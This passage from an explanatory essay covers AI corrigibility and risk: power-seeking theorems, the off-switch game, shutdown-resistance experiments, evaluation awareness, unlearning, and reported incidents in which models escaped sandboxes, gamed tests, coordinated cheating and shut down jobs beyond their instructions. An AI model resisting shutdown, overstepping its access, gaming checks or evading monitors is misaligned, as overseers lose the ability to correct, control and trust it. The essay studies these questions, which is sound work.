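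The better-behaved Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. A model that recognises a test has understood what people want from it at that moment, and models that recognised the test generally held back. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain in situations that do not look like tests.

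Barnett's proposal may also be useful because a model's answers can differ from its actions. If copies of a model judge the evidence more accurately when they have no stake in the task, developers can ask such a copy about each proposed act before another copy carries it out. This check could block the act even if the working copy didn't care about the answer. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents. But a different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack from Anthropic's own testing, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. The checking copy would probably do better if it saw the evidence and the proposed act without the working copy's explanation.

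## Does a system that knows more still accept correction?

Any check on an AI system, whether a second copy that vets its plans or an off switch, helps only if the system leaves it working. Some writers think a capable system will tend to disable such checks whatever its goal is. Others have tried to design machines whose uncertainty about what people want leads them to accept correction. But a machine that keeps learning about people will become less uncertain, which weakens its reason to accept correction.

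### Why almost any goal could favour staying on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument about goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He expected advanced systems of any design to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and gather resources. He called these tendencies *drives*, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess, which will try to stop anyone from turning it off because it can't play when it is off.

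An ordinary chess program represents only the board, so it cannot plan to prevent someone from unplugging the computer. Omohundro was describing a system that can also predict how its actions will affect the world, including itself. His argument therefore applies to a chess program only once it knows a good deal about things other than chess.

Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He lists five sub-goals that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Keeping one's present goals is the most directly relevant to correction, because an agent that judges any new goal by its present one, like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise such reasons.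 If he is right, learning more can make a system harder to correct even though its final goal stays the same.

Other considerations can outweigh these reasons. Software that can copy itself may have little use for preserving any particular copy. More intelligence may not be worth the resources it takes. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An agent with equally powerful rivals may have nothing left to acquire. But a modest goal does not make an agent safe. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips and then uses ever more resources to check that it has made 32, because its goal gives it no other use for them.

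### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues developed the first formal theory of this tendency in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They study *Markov decision processes*, simplified worlds in which an agent chooses an action at each step and collects a reward that depends on its state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that no other rule can beat. They define an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible reward functions.

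Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is "off", and each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that is already off gets 0.5 on average, while one that can still choose gets the highest of the four rewards, which averages 0.8. It chooses "off" only when that state has the highest reward, which happens one time in four. With a thousand other states to choose from, it would choose "off" only one time in 1,001.

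The theorem does not depend on random rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 an optimal agent avoids it. Turner and colleagues extend this counting to much larger worlds. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, the best long-run policy avoids immediate death.

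The proof covers only optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of fully visible states. Trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated worlds. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to such systems, but leave that for future work. The shutdown result also concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that maximises only the reward from its next step has no general reason to keep its options open.

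Like the orthogonality thesis, the theorem is about possible goals, not likely ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They do not prove that a power-seeking agent will take power from people.

### Three objections

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that fears of this kind project human nature onto machines. Evolution gave people a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve that way. Omohundro's argument doesn't require an instinct, though. Bostrom compares sub-goals such as survival to filling in a tax return, which people do without any urge to because it spares them trouble later. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. LeCun and Zador are still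 right that a machine need not value survival for its own sake, the way an animal does. The coffee robot has no reason to resist shutdown once it has delivered the coffee.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that although power may be useful for many goals, the theorems do not show that an agent will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. A million dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to steal it. Those who worry about AI can reply that people hold back because they care about others or fear prison, and that a very powerful machine might do neither. This is a good reply about a machine with bad goals, but it implies that the danger depends on goals as well as capability.

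Gallow, also a philosopher, used decision theory to test the thesis on agents with random desires. He found that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep more options open, but found no such tendency towards the other sub-goals on Bostrom's list. According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), he concluded that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but does not make catastrophe the default outcome. Bales and colleagues reply that his negative results depend on assuming random desires, and that both sides should pay more attention to the goals AI systems are likely to have.

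The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that machines would always want to improve themselves, because a machine might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. His argument and Gallow's both weaken the case for expecting a machine to gather unlimited power. They give less reason to expect that machines will accept correction, because a machine that preserves its desires and keeps its options open already has some reason to resist being corrected.

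### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, looked for a design that would remove this reason. The paper expresses mathematically Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about people's wishes. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait, which leaves the human free to switch it off.

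Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability p and −10 otherwise, while doing nothing is worth 0. The human misjudges the action with probability e, whether it is good or bad. The two main options are then worth:

acting at once = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

waiting = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

| Machine's confidence that the action is good (p) | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | The machine waits if e is below |
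|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10e | 0.001 |

When p is above one half, the machine waits only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, only if it estimates that the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

A more certain machine tolerates less human error. Suppose it proposes 100 actions to a human who misjudges one in ten. If the machine is right 60% of the time, the human wrongly blocks six of the 60 good proposals but catches 36 of the 40 bad ones, so waiting for the human is clearly worthwhile. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the human wrongly blocks 9.5 good proposals on average and catches only 4.5 bad ones, because there are fewer bad proposals to catch and the human's error rate hasn't changed.

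Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine, however confident, never loses by waiting for a human who always judges correctly. A machine that is completely certain will wait only for such a human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when human judgement is imperfect, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

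Sometimes people would want the machine to ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't.

### When confidence is justified and when it is not

When a confident machine stops waiting for a human, the effect depends on whether its confidence is justified. In the example of 100 proposals, a machine that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time produces a total value of 900 by acting on all of them. Waiting for a human with a 10% error rate would reduce the total to 850, so ignoring the human is slightly beneficial here.

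Now suppose the machine is just as confident but has misunderstood what people value, so that only 40 of its 100 proposals are good. If it acts on all of them, the total is −200, whereas waiting for the same human would have produced +300. The machine can't detect its mistake from its own calculation, which is the same in both cases. Waiting lowers the total by 50 when the machine's confidence is justified, but raises it by 500 when its confidence is misplaced in this way. If the chance of that is more than about one in eleven, people are better off with a machine that always waits.

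The stakes also change how much human error a machine will accept before it acts without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that is 90% confident its owner would like an expensive hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. The assistant will book without asking if the chance that her answer misleads it exceeds about 1.2%, because a wrong refusal loses 45 on average, while a bad booking loses only 5.

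A machine that gives due weight to rare disasters is easier to correct, provided it recognises them as disasters. Suppose the machine in the first example is 95% confident that acting will gain 10, but sees a 5% chance of losing 1,000. Acting at once is then worth −40.5 on average, so its best alternative to waiting is to do nothing. It will wait for a human who makes mistakes up to about 16% of the time, compared with 5% in the first example.

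Learning more about people can also weaken deference by making the machine doubt what they tell it. Neth points out that people lie about their preferences, even to themselves. Designers could try to build a machine that ignores this possibility, but it would be bad at any task that requires an accurate understanding of human psychology. He also argues that some machines might not value learning what people want. For example, a machine that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it.

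Designers can't solve the problem just by keeping the machine very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. A company that sells such a machine would therefore have a reason to make it more confident.

### Fully updated deference

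The game also assumes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Yudkowsky calls the resulting difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's reply to Russell's research group. A machine defers because it has something to learn from people, so once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning and then act.

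In the first example, with p = 0.6 and a human who makes mistakes 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Suppose the machine could instead block the switch and study people until it misjudged only 2% of actions. It would then expect to gain 6 − 0.2 = 5.8, so it would block the switch while still very unsure what people want.

This would do no harm if studying people led the machine to their real values, but it may be uncertain about the wrong question. Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would listen carefully to what people said about colours, but it could not learn from their answers that they don't want the paperclips.

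Defenders of Russell's approach reply that the objection combines two problems. If the machine starts with a range of possibilities that includes people's actual values, and it reasons well, it will be right when it eventually stops deferring. The problem is the starting range if it leaves those values out. They also expect that no real machine will ever learn everything, so some uncertainty will remain. This is a fair reply to the claim that uncertainty can't help at all, but it requires designers to choose the right starting range, and an off switch is most needed when they haven't.

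### A single wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can remove a machine's reason to obey. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value the risky plan has and can advise the machine. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the machine would value the bad outcome at +54.

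A machine with this error prefers the risky plan whatever the human says. Because that plan looks better to it in either case, it will attribute an order to stop to the small rate of human error that its programmers told it to expect. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which costs 2.5 on average. The machine can never gain more than 2, so people would be better off without it. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine ignores that too. Carey then tries several repairs:

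| Repair | What the faulty machine does | Can people expect to benefit overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-code obedience to the shutdown command | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 on average |
| The same, but the machine can avoid the situation in which the command works | Avoids it | No |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a machine without the error | No, the result is zero |
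| Make shutting down worth as much to the machine as carrying on | Allows shutdown if avoiding it has a small cost, but avoids it if doing so brings a small gain | Only in the first case |

The example is artificial, and Carey chose the numbers to make the error serious, but his general point is sound. People need an off switch most when other precautions have failed, so it should depend on as few things working correctly as possible. He would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify than on a complete and accurate model of human values. The second row of the table shows the limit of this approach, because a capable machine may find a way to bypass the module.

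### Tests on real models

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of questions and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some leading models resisted, sometimes even after the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats this as evidence that some current systems may resist shutdown in some situations. It asks whether the evidence also supports the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. It argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

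The models may also have been confused. They had questions to finish and a warning about the script, and a model that carried on may have misjudged which mattered more. A clearer instruction should end the resistance if confusion is the cause, but some resistance should remain if the model has a goal that shutdown would frustrate. The wording of the instructions made a considerable difference in Schlatter and colleagues' tests, which suggests that confusion was part of the cause. Confusion is a less convincing explanation for models that disobeyed an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Even those models need not have valued survival, since the goal of finishing the questions would have been enough to make them resist.

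An incident in 2026 looked more like power-seeking. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated tests at OpenAI in which more than 1,200 agents worked on tasks that, by mistake, had no legitimate solution. The agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of containment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, pointed out that the agents also sought better internet access because it might be useful to the group, with no specific plan for it.

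This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and it is hard to explain as confusion about instructions. In May 2025, AI Frontiers argued that language models did not appear to be maximisers of any kind, because they learned mostly by imitating people. It also warned that newer training methods, which reward correct answers to problems that a computer can check, might make models less humanlike. The 2026 incident fits that warning better than the argument about imitation.

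## Are newer AI models safer or riskier?

A single incident like the one at OpenAI can't show whether AI models are becoming more dangerous, because an older model with the same tools might have behaved just as badly if it had been skilful enough. Comparing models requires separating how inclined each is to do harm from how much harm it could do. Anthropic tried to do this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reached two conclusions that seem to contradict each other.

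### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure". It also wrote that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company had released.

The company explained this by comparing mountain guides. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs, and such guides can reach the most dangerous parts of them. Anthropic gave three reasons why something similar is true of AI models:

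- When a more capable model acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding, it can do more harm. Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at breaking into computers.
- A more capable model often works in ways that an ordinary user finds unfamiliar, so casual checks catch less.
- A more capable model does useful work with more independence and wider access, which tempts users to watch it less closely.

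Every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had used looked less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on tests that isolate what a model is inclined to do. Anthropic therefore attributed Mythos Preview's added risk to greater capability and the new uses that came with it, not to worse alignment.

These invented figures show how both conclusions can be true:

| | Older model | Newer model |
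|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Rate of harmful acts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Number of harmful acts | 10 | 20 |
| Harm per act | 1 | 5 |
| Total harm | 10 | 100 |
| Harm per task | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The newer model is a fifth as likely to cause harm on a given task, yet it causes ten times as much harm in total. Average harm per task is the same for both models, so the increase comes entirely from the newer model doing more tasks, which presumably also produces more useful work. This comparison gives someone choosing a model for a single task no reason to prefer the older one, but a regulator concerned with total harm would have reason to worry about the newer one.

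Some of the incidents behind Anthropic's conclusion required rare skill. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a *sandbox*, a computer closed off from the outside, and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model found a way onto the internet and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Another incident required only permission to stop other people's jobs. A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and the model shut down every similar job anyone in the company was running, despite warnings to be careful.

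The older model's better record on escapes is weak evidence of restraint, because a model that can't turn software flaws into working attacks will seldom break out of anything. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a later version of the test.

Anthropic's claim about alignment also has a weakness, because the measures on which Mythos Preview did so well had missed some of its worst behaviour. The company's automated audits struggled to reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened, and it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let its staff use them. Anthropic has since improved the measures and saw no equally severe incidents with the final version.

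Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. Earlier Claude models had shown no sign of dangerous, consistently pursued goals. Such a record is most informative about a new model that closely resembles the old ones, and Anthropic gave it less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was unusually large.

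Anthropic also became a little less confident between versions of the document. The first version described an achievable path to keeping risks low, but in a revised version the company claimed only that it could significantly improve on the kinds of failure it had already identified.

### The ratings since April

Later models did not improve steadily. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be about as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview. The summary of Mythos 5's system card first listed the alignment risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed assessment. A few days later Anthropic also rated Claude Sonnet 5's risk "very low", but considered it riskier than earlier Sonnet models.

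In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its general risk rating from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release. Withholding a model removes the risk from outside customers, but the April update mainly concerned what a model might do inside its developer.

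Anthropic wrote in September that the higher rating reflected the company's greater uncertainty after the incidents. The rating does not mean that the models had become worse. One incident, in January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so part of the evidence concerned a model older than Mythos Preview.

These incidents were extremely rare in the records Anthropic searched. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. But in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity like the one in the UK test, so the search doesn't show how often models misbehave when they have the chance.

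Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), on 9 November with the risk still at "low". In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

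Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these system cards in detail, tentatively agreed with the rating. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he called such ratings "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions. However, it makes the ratings hard to compare, since nobody can say how much more expected harm "low" allows than "very low".

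OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

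The shelved model shows why comparing only released models can be misleading. Suppose half of all new models are worse aligned than their predecessors, and companies shelve all of those. Each released model would then look like an improvement, even though training was as likely to worsen alignment as to improve it.

### Capability or training?

Anthropic's 2026 results do not fit the idea that greater capability by itself makes models worse aligned, because its more capable models did not always do worse on alignment tests. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on its automated audit. But Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5, which it outperformed on most capability tests, and better than Sonnet 5, which belongs to a less capable class than either Mythos model. In July, Anthropic had also found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5,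 which was no more capable overall than a model the company had already released.

Comparing versions of one model gives better evidence, because much less changes between them. The worst Mythos Preview incidents came from versions made before some of Anthropic's most effective training changes. The drop from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test happened as the models became more capable. Both comparisons suggest that training affects behaviour more than capability does, though part of the drop could also come from models recognising the test.

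A model can also be safer than others in some ways and riskier in others. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it helped with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A single alignment score doesn't show these differences, and which model is safer may depend on the job.

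Capability and training are hard to separate completely, because developers use training to produce both. In its April update, Anthropic listed several ways in which training could create bad behaviour by accident:

- Training may directly reward a bad act, such as writing a program that recognises its tests and returns the expected answers.
- A small fault that training rewards may develop into different and more serious ones.
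- Bad behaviour learned from the original text may survive later training. Anthropic believes this is why Claude models have resorted to blackmail in some tests.
- Rewards that look harmless one by one may together teach the wrong lesson. In theory, rewarding long-term planning could teach a model to seek power.
- A model may deliberately behave well during training to hide other aims.

The fourth of these gives some support to people who fear capability, since long-term planning also makes an agent more useful. Anthropic looked for training tasks that would make it worthwhile to gain influence or resources, and found none that scored highly on its criteria. Its researchers had also deliberately produced misaligned models, but small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce one with subtle or consistent bad aims. That work used models from the Sonnet 4 generation, which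 Anthropic says greatly limits what the results imply about Mythos Preview.

### Consistent errors and random ones

A system that keeps making the same mistake may be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that makes a different mistake each time is probably not pursuing any goal by making them. The difference matters because the argument about instrumental convergence assumes a system that sticks to its goal. In January 2026 Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind of error language models make. They put the same question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

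error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*. In these invented examples the right answer is 100, and a model with two answers gives each of them half the time:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
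|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 or 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 104 or 116 | 100 | 36 | 136 | 26% |
| 101 or 107 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 36% |

A model that moved from the third row to the fourth would make much smaller errors, but a larger share of its remaining error would be random. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the same split that compares probabilities instead of numbers.

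Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about risky attitudes, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one disconnection question almost every time it was asked.

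The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more random their errors became. Hägele and colleagues checked whether this was only because harder questions take more reasoning. They split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Both groups were about equally accurate, but errors were considerably more random in the group with more reasoning.

Model size had no such uniform effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as random as those of smaller models, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct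 goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, greater capability is less alarming than the instrumental convergence thesis suggests, but an erratic system that controls a power station can still do a great deal of damage. Averaging several answers reduces random error, but this doesn't work for irreversible actions such as deleting a database.

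Hägele and colleagues point out an important limit of this result. Their tasks had clear targets, so there was little chance of rewarding the wrong thing. When the reward is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer other errors. The recommender that raised revenue at the expense of diversity and well-being is an example of this situation. The models they tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

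Random error does not necessarily dominate in longer tasks, either. Suppose each step of a task adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a steady drift of 0.1 in one direction. After ten steps the variance is 10 and the squared bias is only 1. After 1,000 steps the variance is 1,000, but the squared bias is 10,000. A slight but constant bias towards finishing the task whatever the consequences could therefore matter most in the long jobs that people now give to agents. The one-sided reasoning in the UK test looks more like such a bias than like random error.

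### How much effort alignment takes as models grow

Even if larger models can be made to behave well, the effort required might grow faster than developers can afford. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured this effort in a study from October that was *preregistered*, meaning that he fixed the analysis in advance. He treats each kind of problem separately and assumes that

effort = a × N<sup>α</sup>

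where N is the size of the model, a is a constant and effort means the training needed to reach a fixed safety target. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model, so a safety budget that grows in proportion to the model will eventually be more than enough. If α is above 1, the budget will eventually fall short.

| Problem | Models | Exponent α | Effort for a model ten times as large |
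|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky attitudes that the model states | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Inputs designed to fool the model | Pythia models trained to classify text | 0.60 | 4 times |
| *Sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | 0.89, but too uncertain to classify | 8 times |

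The first three results are encouraging. Canale also planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and tried to train it away. Training that used the trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples. General safety training without the trigger failed at four of the five model sizes. Knowing what to look for may therefore matter more than how much training a problem needs.

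Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models. His largest model had 72 billion parameters, his tests offered only two answers, and he saved compute by training only a small part of the network. Each exponent applies only to one problem, one training method and one test, so a better training method could change it.

He also proves that measurements on small models can be too optimistic when the time needed to fix different problems grows at different rates. Suppose a common problem takes 100 hours to fix in a small model, and that time grows with the square root of the model's size. A rarer problem takes one hour, but its time grows in proportion to size. In a model 100 times as large, the total rises from 101 hours to 1,100. Extending that trend to a model a million times as large gives about 130,000 hours, but the true total is 1.1 million, because the rarer problem now accounts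 for most of the time. In Canale's data, the exponents for false answers and risky attitudes did rise towards 1 at the larger sizes.

Earlier studies disagree about whether larger models are safer. In these studies, larger models were more sycophantic and easier to corrupt with poisoned training data, but larger versions of some models trained on human feedback were harder to provoke into bad behaviour. Most of these comparisons covered only two to five model sizes.

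A fixed safety target may also be too lenient for a more capable model. In the invented comparison of two models, the newer one's rate of harmful acts would have to fall to 1 in 50,000 to bring total harm back down to 10. Canale's exponents describe the effort needed to hold a failure rate steady, and cutting it fiftyfold would take more.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Most of these comparisons depend on tests, and capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. It probably rises with capability because the skills that help a model spot a forged invoice at work also help it spot an implausible company in a test. Canale cites a benchmark on which more advanced models were better at telling tests from real use, though nobody had isolated the effect of size.

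Anthropic estimates evaluation awareness by having an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript, which a judge then scores from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test influenced something the model chose to do. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

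UK AISI reported a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases in its test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. UK AISI counted every case in which the model considered this possibility, whereas Anthropic counts only those in which awareness affected a choice.

Suppose auditors find bad conduct in 0.1% of all test transcripts, and a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of tests, it misbehaves in about 0.18% of the rest, less than double the reported rate. If it recognises 96%, it misbehaves in 2.5% of the rest, 25 times the reported rate. The rate in unrecognised tests is a better guide than the reported rate to what the model would do when it saw no sign of a test.

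A clean record loses value in the same way. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw that makes it misbehave in 20% of tests, unless it recognises the test, in which case it behaves perfectly. Each model takes 20 tests:

| Share of tests that a flawed model recognises | Chance that it passes all 20 | Chance that a model which passed is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12% | 1.3% |
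| 95% | 82% | 8.3% |

In the last row, 20 clean results reduce the estimated chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8.3%.

However, recognising a test may not always improve a model's behaviour. A model may behave better if it thinks someone is judging its character, but worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and no real person is at risk. This may partly explain what Mythos 5 did in the UK test. Greater awareness of tests could therefore make models look less safe than they are, as well as safer.

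This uncertainty is the basis of cheema's criticism. Anthropic publishes how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested, but gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed its behaviour, or in which direction. cheema argues that the important property is *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model could recognise every test and still be trustworthy if this never changed its behaviour.

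Anthropic shares much of this concern. In the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, it tells the model to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The August *Risk Report* lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Help Net Security reports that the company considers Mythos 5.2's real-world behaviour harder to predict because the model so often says it suspects it is being tested.

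Counting how often models mention their suspicions may also become less reliable, because a model that can control what appears in its written reasoning could leave them out. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at this kind of control.

Ordinary use gives a model fewer reasons to suspect a test, so it provides better evidence, but the evidence accumulates slowly when harmful acts are rare. Even if a model commits no harmful acts, it takes about 150,000 tasks to show with 95% confidence that its rate of them is below 1 in 50,000. The newer model in the invented comparison does only 100,000 tasks, which is too few to show that it meets that standard.

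## Can a system be made safer by limiting what it knows?

Since a clean record takes so long to build, developers might prefer a model that could do little damage even if it behaved badly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divides the ways of controlling a very intelligent machine into two groups. *Capability control* limits what the machine can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world or withholding information. *Motivation selection* shapes its goals. In the formula for expected harm, capability control mostly lowers the chance of success and the size of the harm, while motivation selection lowers the chance of an attempt.

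Bostrom calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". A machine that isn't allowed to learn or act is safe but useless, so its owners will be tempted to loosen the limits. Withholding information may also fail, because a far more intelligent machine might work out a good deal from very little, including facts about its makers from its own design. According to an essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom thinks either kind of control has to be in place before a machine becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it could have a decisive advantage over people.

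These are reasons to doubt that limits will hold forever against a superintelligence. They apply much less to today's models, and several groups have tried to make those models ignorant of particular subjects.

### Removing knowledge after training

Early on, researchers tried to remove knowledge from finished models, a process they call *unlearning*. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and academic partners released WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which consists of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test knowledge related to weapons without being dangerous themselves, and the designers removed sensitive material before release.

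"The WMDP Benchmark" also introduced an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous topics while training it to process everything else as before. One model's score on the biology questions fell from about 64% to 31% (guessing would score 25%), while its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about one point.

But a little further training brought the knowledge back. Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that it is extremely hard to remove a capability once a model has it. Several groups have therefore tried to stop models from acquiring the knowledge at all.

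### Leaving knowledge out of training

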